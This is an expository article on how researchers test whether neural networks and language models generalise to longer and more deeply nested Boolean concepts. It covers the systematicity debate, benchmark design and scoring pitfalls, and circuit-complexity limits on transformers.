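# Testing whether neural networks and agents generalise to longer and more deeply nested concepts

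## What it means to generalise to longer concepts

A Boolean concept is a rule that combines attributes with AND, OR and NOT and is true or false of each object or scene. "Red and not square" is a short one. Researchers use such concepts to test whether a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) has learned how AND, OR and NOT work, or only the particular concepts in its training. They train or prompt the network on short concepts and then ask it about longer ones. The question predates current AI systems and goes back to a dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether networks could have structured thoughts. The vocabulary of that dispute still shapes the tests.

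Consider a concept somewhat longer than anyone would use in conversation:

(red AND NOT square) OR NOT (blue OR (circle AND large))

The concept "(red AND NOT square) OR NOT (blue OR (circle AND large))" can be drawn as a tree, with its main OR at the root and its attributes at the ends of the branches. The length of a concept is the number of attribute mentions in its expression, here five. Its depth is the number of steps from the root to the deepest attribute. "Circle" is four steps down (OR to NOT, NOT to OR, OR to AND, AND to "circle"), so the depth is 4.

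Evaluation of the concept starts at the attributes and works upwards. A small green circle is not red, so "red AND NOT square" is false. On the other side, the object is not large, so "circle AND large" is false. It is not blue either, so the inner OR is false, and the NOT above it gives true. The whole concept is therefore "false OR true", which is true. For a small blue square, the left side is also false, but the inner OR is true because the object is blue. The NOT then gives false, so the whole concept is false.

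### A finite grammar with unlimited concepts

A grammar of one line generates every concept of this kind, where the arrow means "can be" and the bars separate the options:

C → attribute | NOT C | (C AND C AND …) | (C OR C OR …)

The grammar is recursive because C appears on both sides of the arrow. Any finished concept can therefore be part of a bigger one, and there is no longest concept. Even if AND and OR join only two concepts at a time, the number of expressions grows quickly with depth. The five attributes of the example give 5 expressions of depth 0, 60 up to depth 1, 7,265 up to depth 2, over 105 million up to depth 3, and about 22 quadrillion up to depth 4. No learner meets more than a tiny fraction of these. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues,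 2024) describes gaining an open-ended expressive capacity from finite learning as the reason compositionality has long seemed central to human intelligence.

Although there is no limit to the number of expressions, the number of distinct meanings can be finite. In a world of three colours (red, blue, green), two shapes and two sizes, there are 12 kinds of object, so there are only 2¹², or 4,096, ways to label each kind true or false. Many long expressions must therefore label the objects exactly as some short one does. For instance, the running example is true of everything except blue objects and large green circles.

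### New combinations, longer chains, deeper nesting

Suppose that training contains concepts up to length 2 and depth 2. These limits are the cutoff, the greatest length or depth that occurs in training. A concept can then be new in several ways:

| Concept | Length | Depth | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| red AND NOT square | 2 | 2 | nothing, it occurs in training |
| blue AND NOT circle | 2 | 2 | the combination |
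| red OR blue OR circle OR large | 4 | 1 | the length |
| NOT (red AND NOT square) | 2 | 3 | the depth |
| the running example | 5 | 4 | all of these |

An extrapolation test contains only concepts that are beyond the cutoff and whose attributes and operators all occurred in training. A new concept within the cutoff, such as "blue AND NOT circle", does not qualify.

A network that handles new combinations of attributes may still fail on longer chains. For example, it could learn a template, "X AND NOT Y", with two slots that accept any attribute. It would then handle every new pair but could not represent a chain of four attributes.

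Longer chains are not necessarily more deeply nested. A procedure that reads from left to right, keeps one running answer and ignores the brackets can correctly evaluate a chain of ORs or a chain of ANDs of any length. When it applies the running example to the small green circle, its answer is false after "red" and "AND NOT square", true after "OR NOT blue" and "OR circle", and false after "AND large", but the correct answer is true. For the small blue square it also ends on false, which is correct only by luck. Nested concepts require a system to store a partial result, work out another part and then combine the two, which flat chains never require.

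*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) uses the prefix "super-" to show how little knowledge unlimited length can require. Anyone who knows that "super-" attaches to adjectives can in principle understand "super-good", "super-super-good" and so on forever. The usual terminology blurs the difference between length and nesting. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, illustrate the ability to handle longer inputs with the step from "A and B" to "A and B and C", but they also count nested versions of familiar phrases under the same heading.

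### The argument over structured thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued against connectionism, which tries to explain thought using networks of simple units that pass activation to one another. It defended the "classical" view that thoughts, like sentences, have parts arranged in a syntax, and that mental processes respond to that arrangement. The main terms used in later tests come from two of its arguments.

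Productivity is the capacity to understand expressions longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. The argument from productivity is that people, whose brains are finite, can in principle understand an unbounded number of sentences because they build the meaning of a whole recursively from the meanings of its parts. On this argument, their mental representations must also have parts.

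The claim that people can "in principle" understand unboundedly long sentences is open to the objection that nobody actually does. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland raised this objection with the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers cannot understand even though its nesting is only modestly deep. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people may possess a rule but run out of memory while applying it. Performance often improves with more time or with pencil and paper, and other recursive sentences are easy to understand, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built.

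A network that fails an extrapolation test may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but too little memory to carry it out. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the second explanation was not available for networks. A Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, can receive more memory tape with no change to its program, whereas adding units to a network alters its connections and so makes it a different machine. This was a fair point about the networks of 1988, but it has less force against a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, because the written text can serve as the tape.

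Fodor and Pylyshyn's other argument does not depend on a claim about infinity. It is based on systematicity, the capacity to understand new combinations of parts and rules that one already understands. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might understand one and not the other, because each phrase can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers must represent the two sentences using shared parts, and they extended this conclusion from language to thought. They argued that a connectionist network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, while a network with them merely implements a classical symbol system.

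Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument also applies to networks that implement a classical computer. If it were sound, those networks could not combine meanings either, but everyone agrees that they can. Chalmers traced the mistake to the 1988 paper's central example, a network with one unit per concept. Such a network can represent "the girl loves John" only by switching on the units for the girl, loving and John, and it would switch on the same units for "John loves the girl".

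Distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many units, need not have this defect. In the scheme of Paul Smolensky, one of the first to answer the 1988 paper, a sentence is a sum of products. Each product multiplies a list of numbers for a filler (the girl) by a list of numbers for its role (the one who loves):

girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ beloved

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Swapping the girl and John changes the sum, so the two sentences now have different representations. If the role patterns are distinct enough, a further multiplication recovers who fills which role. The same method could store "red" as the left branch of an AND. The parts can be recovered even though the network contains no separate symbol for "red", which is why Smolensky denied that such a network merely implements a classical machine.

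Fodor and McLaughlin raised a subtler objection in 1990, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. They granted that networks can learn to be systematic, but argued that this is a lucky accident, since one can equally train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Several critics answered that a classical program can also lack systematicity, depending on which symbolic rules its author writes.

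It is hard to see how the classicist can answer this last reply, which matters more for testing than the rest of the debate. If neither kind of architecture guarantees systematicity, one has to examine the particular trained system. For a long time few people did so. Frank, looking back after 25 years in *Getting real about systematicity*, complained of the debate's "remarkably weak empirical grounding". The philosophical question also remains open. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) rejects the supposed conflict between systematicity and networks, but maintains that networks still fail to meet a "hard" form of the challenge. Behaviour alone may not settle the question, since a network can answer systematically without structured internal representations.

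### How new is new?

*Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) made the notion testable by grading how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences. A network is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences with familiar structures after training on every word in every permitted position. It is quasi-systematic if it also handles sentences embedded in other sentences, as long as each embedded word has occurred in the same position in some simple sentence. It is strongly systematic if it handles words in positions where they never occurred in training. For example, a strongly systematic network trained on Boolean concepts could interpret "NOT square" even if "square" had never appeared under a NOT.

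Hadley argued that people reach the strong grade early. A child at the zoo who hears "look at the otter" and asks what an otter is may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, using the word in a position where she has never heard it.

Networks that had seemed impressive did worse under this scheme. St. John and McClelland trained one on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences in a tiny language and reported 97% correct on the other 250. Hadley pointed out that each noun or verb fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training set would lack a word in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held back, which is extremely unlikely if the choice is random. The high score therefore showed only weak systematicity. The same reasoning applies to any test that holds back a random sample of Boolean concepts.

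None of these grades requires a sentence deeper than those in training. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a different scale, with separate levels for new formulas, new positions, new constituents and new complexity, by which they meant a new level of embedding. Their network rewrote "if A then B" as "not A or B", and vice versa. They trained it on the 126 inferences that did not contain the symbol s, and in each of five runs it then correctly performed all 162 that did. This is a striking result on new constituents, although the researchers gave the network a code for s that marked it as a proposition. The test did not measure generalisation to greater depth, because the formulas with s were no more deeply nested than the rest.

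The most widely used scheme today comes from *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019). Besides systematicity and productivity, it covers substitutivity (whether swapping in a synonym leaves the answer unchanged), localism (whether the model works out small parts before the larger ones that contain them) and overgeneralisation (whether the model applies a rule even to exceptions during training). *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) still scores models on four of these five properties.

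Hupkes and colleagues tried the scheme on an artificial language of nested string operations, in which "repeat A B C" yields "A B C A B C". The best of the three types of network they trained was a transformer, the design that underlies today's language models. It produced the whole output correctly for 92% of ordinary test items. When they withheld four particular pairs of operations from training and tested on those, accuracy fell to 72%. When they trained on sequences of up to eight operations and tested on nine or more, it fell to 50%.

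So a network's performance on new combinations can differ from its performance on longer inputs. The 50% figure doesn't show whether length or nesting caused the drop, because the test sequences were on average about twice as long as the training sequences (33 symbols against 16) and about twice as deep (8.2 levels against 3.9). Deep sequences were harder even for networks that had trained on them. But at every number of operations, the transformer with the cutoff did worse than the same design trained on the full range, so the missing training examples account for part of the drop.

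### Reading a score

That comparison depends on the training distribution, meaning which examples a network sees in training and how often. A cutoff specifies only where this distribution ends. Hupkes and colleagues matched the lengths and depths of their sequences to those of English sentences, so long sequences were scarce even in the full training set. A network can have a cutoff of 8 even if it saw many examples at depth 2 and only a handful at depth 7.

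A score also needs to be compared with a chance level, the score that a system would reach without understanding the concept. For true-or-false questions, a coin flip gets 50%. If the 12 kinds of object are equally common, a system that always answers "true" gets 58% on the running example, since the concept is true of seven kinds. A system that evaluates only "NOT blue" gets 92%, because it is wrong only about the large green circle. Here "NOT blue" is a shortcut, a rule that fits the cases at hand but is not the intended one and fails elsewhere. The transformer's 50% on string operations, by contrast, is far above chance, because a guess would almost never reproduce an entire output string.

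All of this assumes that the system receives the concept in words or symbols and has to interpret it. In other experiments it receives only objects marked "true" or "false" and has to infer the concept. A longer concept makes the input longer in the first case, but in the second it may come with exactly as many examples as a short one and differ only in how many candidate rules the learner must consider. The examples may also fit more than one rule. A learner that never sees a large green circle has no reason to prefer the running example to "NOT blue", so choosing the shorter rule is sensible, even though it may be scored as a failure to generalise.

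## How an extrapolation test is built and scored

In the simplest extrapolation test, a network receives a written concept and a description of an object, and answers yes or no to whether the object fits the concept. The test designer chooses attributes and operators, samples expressions, sets a cutoff, checks that every part occurs in training, computes the answers, and balances the yes and no cases. A mistake at any of these steps can let a network pass without evaluating the concept, or make it fail for reasons unrelated to length or depth.

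### Sampling the concepts

Attributes are easiest to work with if they vary independently. No object is both red and blue, so a formula that mentions both colours has fewer possible cases than its length suggests. *Hob-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026), a benchmark of Boolean questions about images, avoids this problem in its generated scenes by using ten statements that each concern a different object, so all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of true and false can occur.

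The obvious way to sample expressions, growing a random tree with a coin flip between AND and OR at each node and a random literal at each leaf, works badly at depth because deeper formulas are less likely to separate two objects, that is, to give them different answers. If two objects differ in half of their attributes, a random literal separates them with probability 1/2. If two subformulas each separate the objects with probability p, a random AND or OR of them does so with probability p − p²/2. The probability shrinks because one input often determines the output regardless of the other. It is 0.38 after one level and 0.13 after ten.

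Broutin and Mailler (2015), in *And/Or trees*, proved that as the distance from the root to the nearest attribute grows, a random formula becomes constant in the limit, and is equally likely to be always true or always false. A large sample of such formulas has as many yes answers as no answers, but the object hardly affects any answer.

Wang and colleagues therefore sample formulas from seven templates. One groups the ten statements into five pairs and is true if an odd number of pairs have both statements true. Another nests choices of the form "if s then u, otherwise v". They reject any formula that is true in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the 1,024 cases, and any formula in which even one statement affects the answer in fewer than 2% of cases.

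### Setting the cutoff and checking coverage

Hob-VL has no training set. A designer who trains a network might use concepts up to depth 4 for training and depths 5 to 8 for testing. Every attribute and operator must occur in training, but it is not obvious what should count as occurring. If NOT only precedes single attributes in training, then "NOT (red OR large)" involves a new use of NOT as well as a deeper tree.

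Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a training set is fair only if it shows each operation with every form of argument that it will later take. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) consider this too strict, because people readily understand sentences with structures they have never met. That is a good reason to test operations with new forms of argument, but to do so separately from testing new depths. If training already includes NOT, AND and OR above both attributes and larger subformulas, a failure at depth 5 is easier to attribute to depth.

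Some of the parts that training must cover are not in the grammar. Moisio and colleagues worked with two datasets, COGS and SLOG, in which a network translates English sentences into logical notation. They left out the tests of deeper nesting because the correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training, so a network cannot learn to write them. Similarly, a network that learns a separate code for each input position has no trained code for position 41 if its training inputs stop at 40.

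Designers sometimes pad short inputs with operations that do nothing, so that all inputs have the same length. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that this can ruin a test. They trained small transformers on sequences of operations on strings. In one version, each operation was a random letter-for-letter substitution, so practically no two sequences had the same overall effect. Networks that answered without intermediate steps scored 0% on new sequences of the same length. With padding, they scored nearly 100%, because many of the new sequences were training sequences with the padding in different places.

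The Boolean counterpart is a test concept such as "red OR (red AND large)", which means the same as "red". A correct answer is some evidence that the network can recognise that meaning in an unfamiliar expression, but it does not show that the network can compute a function it has never computed before. The remedy is to compare the truth tables (the answers in every possible case) of all training and test concepts and to report results on the new functions separately.

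Partial overlap between training and test sequences can also raise accuracy. In a second version, with varied operations such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of inputs, and kept equivalent sequences on the same side of the split. Accuracy was 4%, but it rose to 84% when they raised the threshold to 95%, which allowed sequences with looser similarities to fall on both sides. A 1% threshold would be useless for yes-or-no concepts, since two unrelated balanced concepts agree in half of all cases.

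For a pretrained language model, the designer can set a cutoff for the examples in the prompt but not for the model's earlier training. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that such models may already have met the supposedly unseen combinations. They propose dropping the split, showing the model every example and asking for a program that reproduces them all. In their task, four letters determine a grid of 16 cells. A program that exploits the structure needs a table of 40 entries, whereas one that lists all 16 examples needs 320. A particular long, nested Boolean expression is unlikely to have appeared in training, because there are so many possible ones. But program code is full of nested conditions, so the greatest depth the model met in training is unknown.

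### Computing and balancing the answers

The correct answers come from an interpreter, a short program that evaluates each expression from its attributes upwards. Wang and colleagues checked their interpreter with a second, independent program that evaluated all 1,024 cases for each of their 6,000 questions.

The proportion of yes answers varies greatly between formulas. If each literal is independently true half the time, a conjunction of two literals is true in one case out of four, and a conjunction of ten is true in one case out of 1,024. A system that always answers no therefore scores 75% on the shorter conjunction and 99.9% on the longer one, so its accuracy rises steadily with length.

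If the designer balances the ten-literal test by making half the cases true and drawing the rest at random from the 1,023 false cases, always answering "no" now scores only 50%. But a system that reads only the first literal scores 75%, and one that reads three scores 94%. It is better to use false cases in which exactly one literal fails, because the system that reads one literal then catches only a tenth of them and scores 55%.

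A system can score well on formulas of any depth while reading only part of each one. Suppose the formula is "x OR S", where x is true half the time and S is a subformula that is also true half the time, independently of x. A system that ignores S and reports the value of x is right whenever x is true and whenever both are false, so it scores 75%. It would get the same score if S contained a thousand attributes. Balancing the test so that true and false answers are equally common makes the problem worse, because the system's score rises to 83%.

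To detect such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues calculate the highest accuracy a system could reach on each formula if it read only the same two statements every time, assuming all 1,024 cases are equally likely. This accuracy is at most 60% for 3,030 of their 6,000 questions.

The method of balancing can reveal answers. Wang and colleagues put a NOT in front of the whole formula when they need the opposite answer. In their final set, a rule that looks only at the main operator scores 52.5%, so the form of a question still slightly predicts its answer. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, changed the names in a question instead of its form. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. For each yes-or-no question, they found names that made the answer yes and names that made it no, then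 chose between the two versions at random.

### The test below the cutoff

The designer also holds back some concepts below the cutoff. If a network fails on these, its failure on longer ones is no evidence about extrapolation.

The tester must also choose which data to use for tuning settings such as network size and training length. Keysers and colleagues recommend data with the same distribution as the training set. Tuning on deep concepts tests whether a type of network can be adjusted to handle a known kind of novelty, not whether it can handle an unknown one. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* nevertheless describes a validation set drawn partly from the test distribution, to select models with more promise for generalisation. Both practices are defensible, but scores obtained with one are not comparable to scores obtained with the other.

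One training run is rarely enough to score a network reliably. Moisio and colleagues trained 12 copies of a network on each version of COGS, using a different random starting point for each copy. On one version the average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

### Why written length is a poor measure of difficulty

The minimal formula length of a concept is the smallest number of attribute mentions in any expression with its meaning. For example, "(red AND square) OR (red AND large)" has four attribute mentions, but its minimal formula length is three because it can be rewritten as "red AND (square OR large)". The minimal length can never be lower than the number of attributes that affect the answer, as *Generalised and Quotient Models for Random And/Or Trees and Application to Satisfiability* (2015) notes. Broutin and Mailler give an example with a written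 length of eight and a minimal length of three.

Random sampling produces many such inflated formulas. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) considers very long random formulas over n attributes. It proves that when n is large, the probability of obtaining a particular function is roughly proportional to 1/n^L, where L is the size of the function's smallest formula. Each extra unit of size makes a function about n times rarer, so long random formulas mostly have simple meanings. The paper counts operators as well as attributes, so it gives the smallest formula for exclusive or (XOR, "one or the other but not both") a size of 7, whereas XOR's minimal formula length is 4.

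One measure of how much an attribute matters is its influence, the probability that changing it alone would change the answer. Suppose the concept is "red AND (square OR large)" and each attribute is independently true half the time. Changing "red" changes the answer when the object is square, large or both, so its influence is 3/4. Changing "square" changes the answer only when the object is red and not large, so its influence is 1/4. The influence of "large" is also 1/4.

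The certificate size is the smallest number of attribute values in a given case that settles the answer. It varies from object to object:

| Object | Answer | Values that settle it | Certificate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| not red | no | not red | 1 |
| red, square | yes | red, square | 2 |
| red, not square, large | yes | red, large | 2 |
| red, not square, not large | no | not square, not large | 2 |

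A conjunction of ten literals has a certificate size of 10 when it is true and 1 when it is false. In Hob-VL, every formula depends on all ten statements, but certificate sizes range from 3 to 10.

A problem can be easy even if its certificate is large. "An odd number of these ten statements are true" has a certificate size of 10 in every case, and each statement has an influence of 1. But a system can solve it by going through the list and tracking whether the number of true statements so far is odd or even, without handling nested parts.

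### Varying length and depth separately

Since longer expressions are usually deeper as well, a designer who wants to know which of the two causes errors needs concepts like these:

| Concept | Length | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) OR (c AND d) | 4 | 2 |
| a AND (b OR (c AND d)) | 4 | 3 |
| (a AND b AND c AND d) OR (e AND f AND g AND h) | 8 | 2 |
| a AND (b OR (c AND (d OR (e AND (f OR (g AND h)))))) | 8 | 7 |

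AND and OR have to alternate. If every operator in the last row were OR, the depth would still be 7, but a system that ignored the brackets would get the right answer.

The deepest concept in the table has its own weakness, because a system that reads only two of the eight attributes, a and b, can score 92%. If a is false the answer is no, and if a and b are both true the answer is yes. If a is true and b is false, the rest of the formula is false about two thirds of the time, so answering no is usually right. Bushier trees offer less of a shortcut but are much longer at the same depth, so it is wise to include both shapes.

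The number of words also varies independently of the tree. Wang and colleagues present every question both in symbols and in English phrases such as "both of the following conditions hold". The two versions have identical trees, but the median yes-or-no question has 371 words in symbols and about 1,900 in English.

### Pairs of equivalent expressions

De Morgan's laws offer a way to change the depth and keep the meaning:

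A AND B = NOT (NOT A OR NOT B)
A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

Each rewrite, such as changing "A AND B" to "NOT (NOT A OR NOT B)", puts A and B two steps deeper without adding attribute mentions. For example, "red AND NOT square" becomes "NOT (NOT red OR NOT NOT square)". Both forms mention two attributes, so their length is 2, but the depth rises from 2 to 4. With a cutoff at depth 3, the original is below the cutoff and the rewritten form is beyond it, while the correct answer for every object stays the same.

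Wang and colleagues made 3,000 such pairs, with at most three rewrites in each, and verified every pair on all 1,024 cases. They report two rates besides accuracy. The both-correct rate is the proportion of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly. The conflict rate is the proportion of pairs with two valid answers in which those answers differ. The restriction to valid answers matters when a model runs out of tokens before it answers.

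If all answers are valid, simple arithmetic connects these rates:

both-correct rate = accuracy − (conflict rate)/2

A model with 80% accuracy and a 10% conflict rate gets both answers right in 75% of pairs and both wrong in 15%. A second model with the same accuracy but a 40% conflict rate gets both right in 60% of pairs and never gets both wrong. The second model's answers depend heavily on wording, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

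A model can have a low conflict rate without being accurate. On balanced questions, a model that always answers yes has no conflicts and a both-correct rate of 50%. A model that guesses at random has conflicts in half of the pairs and a both-correct rate of 25%.

### Reading an accuracy curve

Researchers usually plot accuracy against length or depth and look for a fall beyond the cutoff. A fall can mean different things depending on how errors combine.

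Consider a tree of XOR gates, in which each gate combines two inputs. Suppose that a network carries out the right procedure but that each gate independently gives the wrong output with probability e. A wrong value entering an XOR gate always reverses its output, so the final answer is right exactly when an even number of gates err. To find the probability of this, assign +1 to each correct gate and −1 to each faulty one. The average value of one gate is 1 − 2e, and the average product over n independent gates is (1 − 2e)ⁿ. The product is +1 when the final answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, so

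P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2

With an error rate of 2% per gate and 31 gates, the network is right only 64% of the time.

AND and OR are more forgiving. If one input of an AND is false, an error in the other makes no difference. For a balanced tree with a random choice of AND or OR at each gate, the probability q of a wrong value becomes q − q²/2 after the next gate, before that gate's own errors. This is the expression that described how deep random formulas lose their power to separate objects, and here the same effect hides mistakes. With e = 0.02 the two kinds of tree compare as follows:

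| Levels | Gates | XOR tree | Random AND/OR tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 3 | 7 | 88% | 94% |
| 4 | 15 | 77% | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 64% | 91% |
| 6 | 63 | 54% | 90% |

A gradual decline can therefore mean that a network has learned the rule but applies it inexactly. Conversely, a network may produce a nearly flat curve on AND/OR formulas even if it makes a fair number of errors or uses a shortcut that depends only on the top of the tree.

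If a network trained on XOR trees of up to three levels scores 98%, 94% and 88% on held-out trees of one, two and three levels, the formula predicts 64% at five levels. A score near 64% would suggest that the error rate per step stays the same past the three-level cutoff, while a score of 50%, which is chance, would suggest that the procedure breaks down there. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the prediction is only a baseline, but it is a fairer one than 100%.

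### Splits that match the parts and vary the combinations

A test set can also be unfamiliar without a cutoff. Keysers and colleagues divide a dataset so that the parts are equally common in training and test but the combinations differ as much as possible. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In a Boolean dataset, the atoms would be the attributes and operators, and "NOT directly above OR" would be a compound.

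They measure both differences with the same formula. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the divergence depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set. If one of them makes up 10% of the training set, the compound divergence is 0.04, but if it is absent from training, the divergence is 0.46.

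A program then assigns examples to the two sets one at a time to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On CFQ this gave a compound divergence of about 0.70, compared with 0.18 for a split by output length. Keysers and colleagues trained three types of network, all designs from the 2010s, which scored over 97% on a random split and below 20% on the splits with maximum divergence. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to datasets that were not generated from a grammar, and requires only that each atom occur at least once in training.

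The maximum-divergence splits of CFQ do not replace extrapolation tests, because their training questions were on average only 4% to 13% shorter than their test questions, and no length cutoff separated the two sets. Across all splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy much better than the difference in length did. But the split by output length was harder than its compound divergence predicted, so length seems to add some difficulty of its own.

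Moisio and colleagues dispute that compound divergence measures the main difficulty in generalising. They kept the test set fixed and added invented words and constructions to the training set of SCAN, a task in which networks translate commands into sequences of actions. Compound divergence and accuracy both rose, whereas in CFQ accuracy fell as divergence rose. The two results are compatible because divergence increases both when the test becomes less familiar and when the training becomes more varied. Divergence can therefore rank different splits of one dataset, but not different training sets.

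Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, proposed a standard evaluation for networks that identify the attributes of objects in images. Its main setting, the similarity index c, is the minimum number of attribute values that a test object must share with its closest match in training. For objects with a size, a shape and a colour, c = 2 means that "small blue cube" may be missing from training, but a close relative such as "small blue ball" must be there. At c = 1, pairs such as "blue cube" may be missing too. At c = 0, some attribute values are new. Camposampiero and colleagues call the c = 0 case extrapolation, whereas the extrapolation tests described here use only familiar attributes.

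Earlier methods that held out a few attributes at a time needed a new training run for every choice of attributes. Camposampiero and colleagues remove blocks of combinations for all the choices at once, so each network needs only one run. In more than 5,000 runs on six image datasets, no network generalised properly at c = 0, and nearly all were perfect when every combination had occurred in training. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. Selecting models by criteria designed to favour generalisation worked no better than selecting them on ordinary held-out training data.

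An index that compares lists of attribute values does not measure nesting. Scores can still be reported separately for one, two and three levels of nesting beyond the cutoff, which is more informative than a single average.

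## What theory says about evaluating nested formulas

A network can fail an extrapolation test because no setting of its parameters would let it evaluate formulas of every depth, or because such a setting exists but training does not find it. Work on the first possibility comes mostly from circuit complexity, which studies how many simple gates a problem requires and how long a chain they must form. Theory about the second is newer and covers fewer kinds of task.

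### The Boolean formula value problem

To apply a concept to an object, one can begin by replacing each attribute with its truth value. For a small green circle, the running example "(red AND NOT square) OR NOT (blue OR (circle AND large))" becomes

(F AND NOT F) OR NOT (F OR (T AND F))

What remains is the Boolean formula value problem: given a formula whose leaves are all T or F, is it true?

Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that formula evaluation is complete for the class NC¹. A problem is in NC¹ if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with at most two inputs, can solve it for inputs of length n using fewer gates than some fixed power of n, with a longest path that grows only in proportion to log n. Doubling the input length therefore adds only a constant number of gates to that path. "Complete" means that formula evaluation is in NC¹ and that every other problem in NC¹ translates into it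 by a simpler computation.

It may seem odd that such a short path is enough, since a formula with 1,000 attribute mentions can be a single chain of depth 999. The solution is to rebalance the formula. Choose a subformula S that contains between a third and two thirds of the attribute mentions, and write

F = (S AND F₁) OR (NOT S AND F₀)

where F₁ is the formula F with "true" in place of S, and F₀ is F with "false" in its place. S, F₁ and F₀ each have at most two thirds of the original mentions, and a circuit can evaluate all three at once. If it splits them again in the same way, 1,000 mentions take at most 15 rounds. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) notes that the rebalancing itself is also an easy computation. For circuits, then, great depth is not an obstacle in its own right, and the number of steps depends on the formula's length.

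### The limit on direct answers

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Each layer updates every list, first by averaging in information from other positions (attention) and then by applying a small network to each position separately. When the model answers directly, it passes the formula through its layers once.

The class TC⁰ describes what such a pass can compute. Like NC¹, it limits the number of gates to a fixed power of n, but the longest path must stay the same length however long the input is. Gates may have any number of inputs, and some can test whether at least a certain number of their inputs are true. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass lies in TC⁰ if the transformer has a fixed number of layers, a size below some fixed power of n, and log precision, meaning that each internal number has a number of bits proportional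 to log n. Roughly speaking, TC⁰ circuits can add many short numbers in a constant number of steps, so a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of this kind can evaluate every formula. If one could, formula evaluation would be in TC⁰. A TC⁰ circuit can translate any NC¹ problem into formula evaluation, so joining the two circuits would solve every NC¹ problem in constant depth. Since TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, the two classes would then be identical.

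In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025), Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna state the result precisely for a family of problems that includes formula evaluation. For any number of layers L and any polynomial P, there is a problem size n at which no log-precision transformer with L layers and fewer than P(n) parameters solves every problem. Feng, Zhang and colleagues had already proved a similar limit for arithmetic expressions in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023).

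Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, although Feng and colleagues report that researchers widely believe they cannot be equal. *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still lists the separation as an open problem. The November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP does not settle it. That proof shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, an algebraic function. But algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

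A bigger limitation for testing is that the theorem concerns formulas of unlimited size. It implies that a transformer fails at some length but does not specify that length. If formulas have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a wide enough network could store every answer.

More realistic networks can also handle long inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated what a fixed number of layers can do on two other problems that, under similar assumptions, no fixed-depth transformer can solve for inputs of every length. One is recognising regular languages, which are sets of strings that a device with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading from left to right. A transformer can do this for strings of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and up to 440,000 symbols with 80 layers, which is about four extra layers for each doubling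 of the string's length. These figures do not transfer directly to Boolean formulas, but they make it implausible that the TC⁰ limit explains why a 12-layer transformer fails at depth 5.

### More layers

Each problem that Yehudai and colleagues study is a tree with a list of numbers at every node. A leaf's answer is its own list. Any other node's answer is whichever of its children's answers has the largest dot product with the node's list (the sum of the products of matching entries). Such a tree can represent a Boolean formula if "true" and OR are both written as (1, 0), and "false" and AND are both written as (0, 1). An AND node then has the answer "false" if any of its children does, and an OR node has the answer "true" if any of its children does. NOT needs a slightly longer construction.

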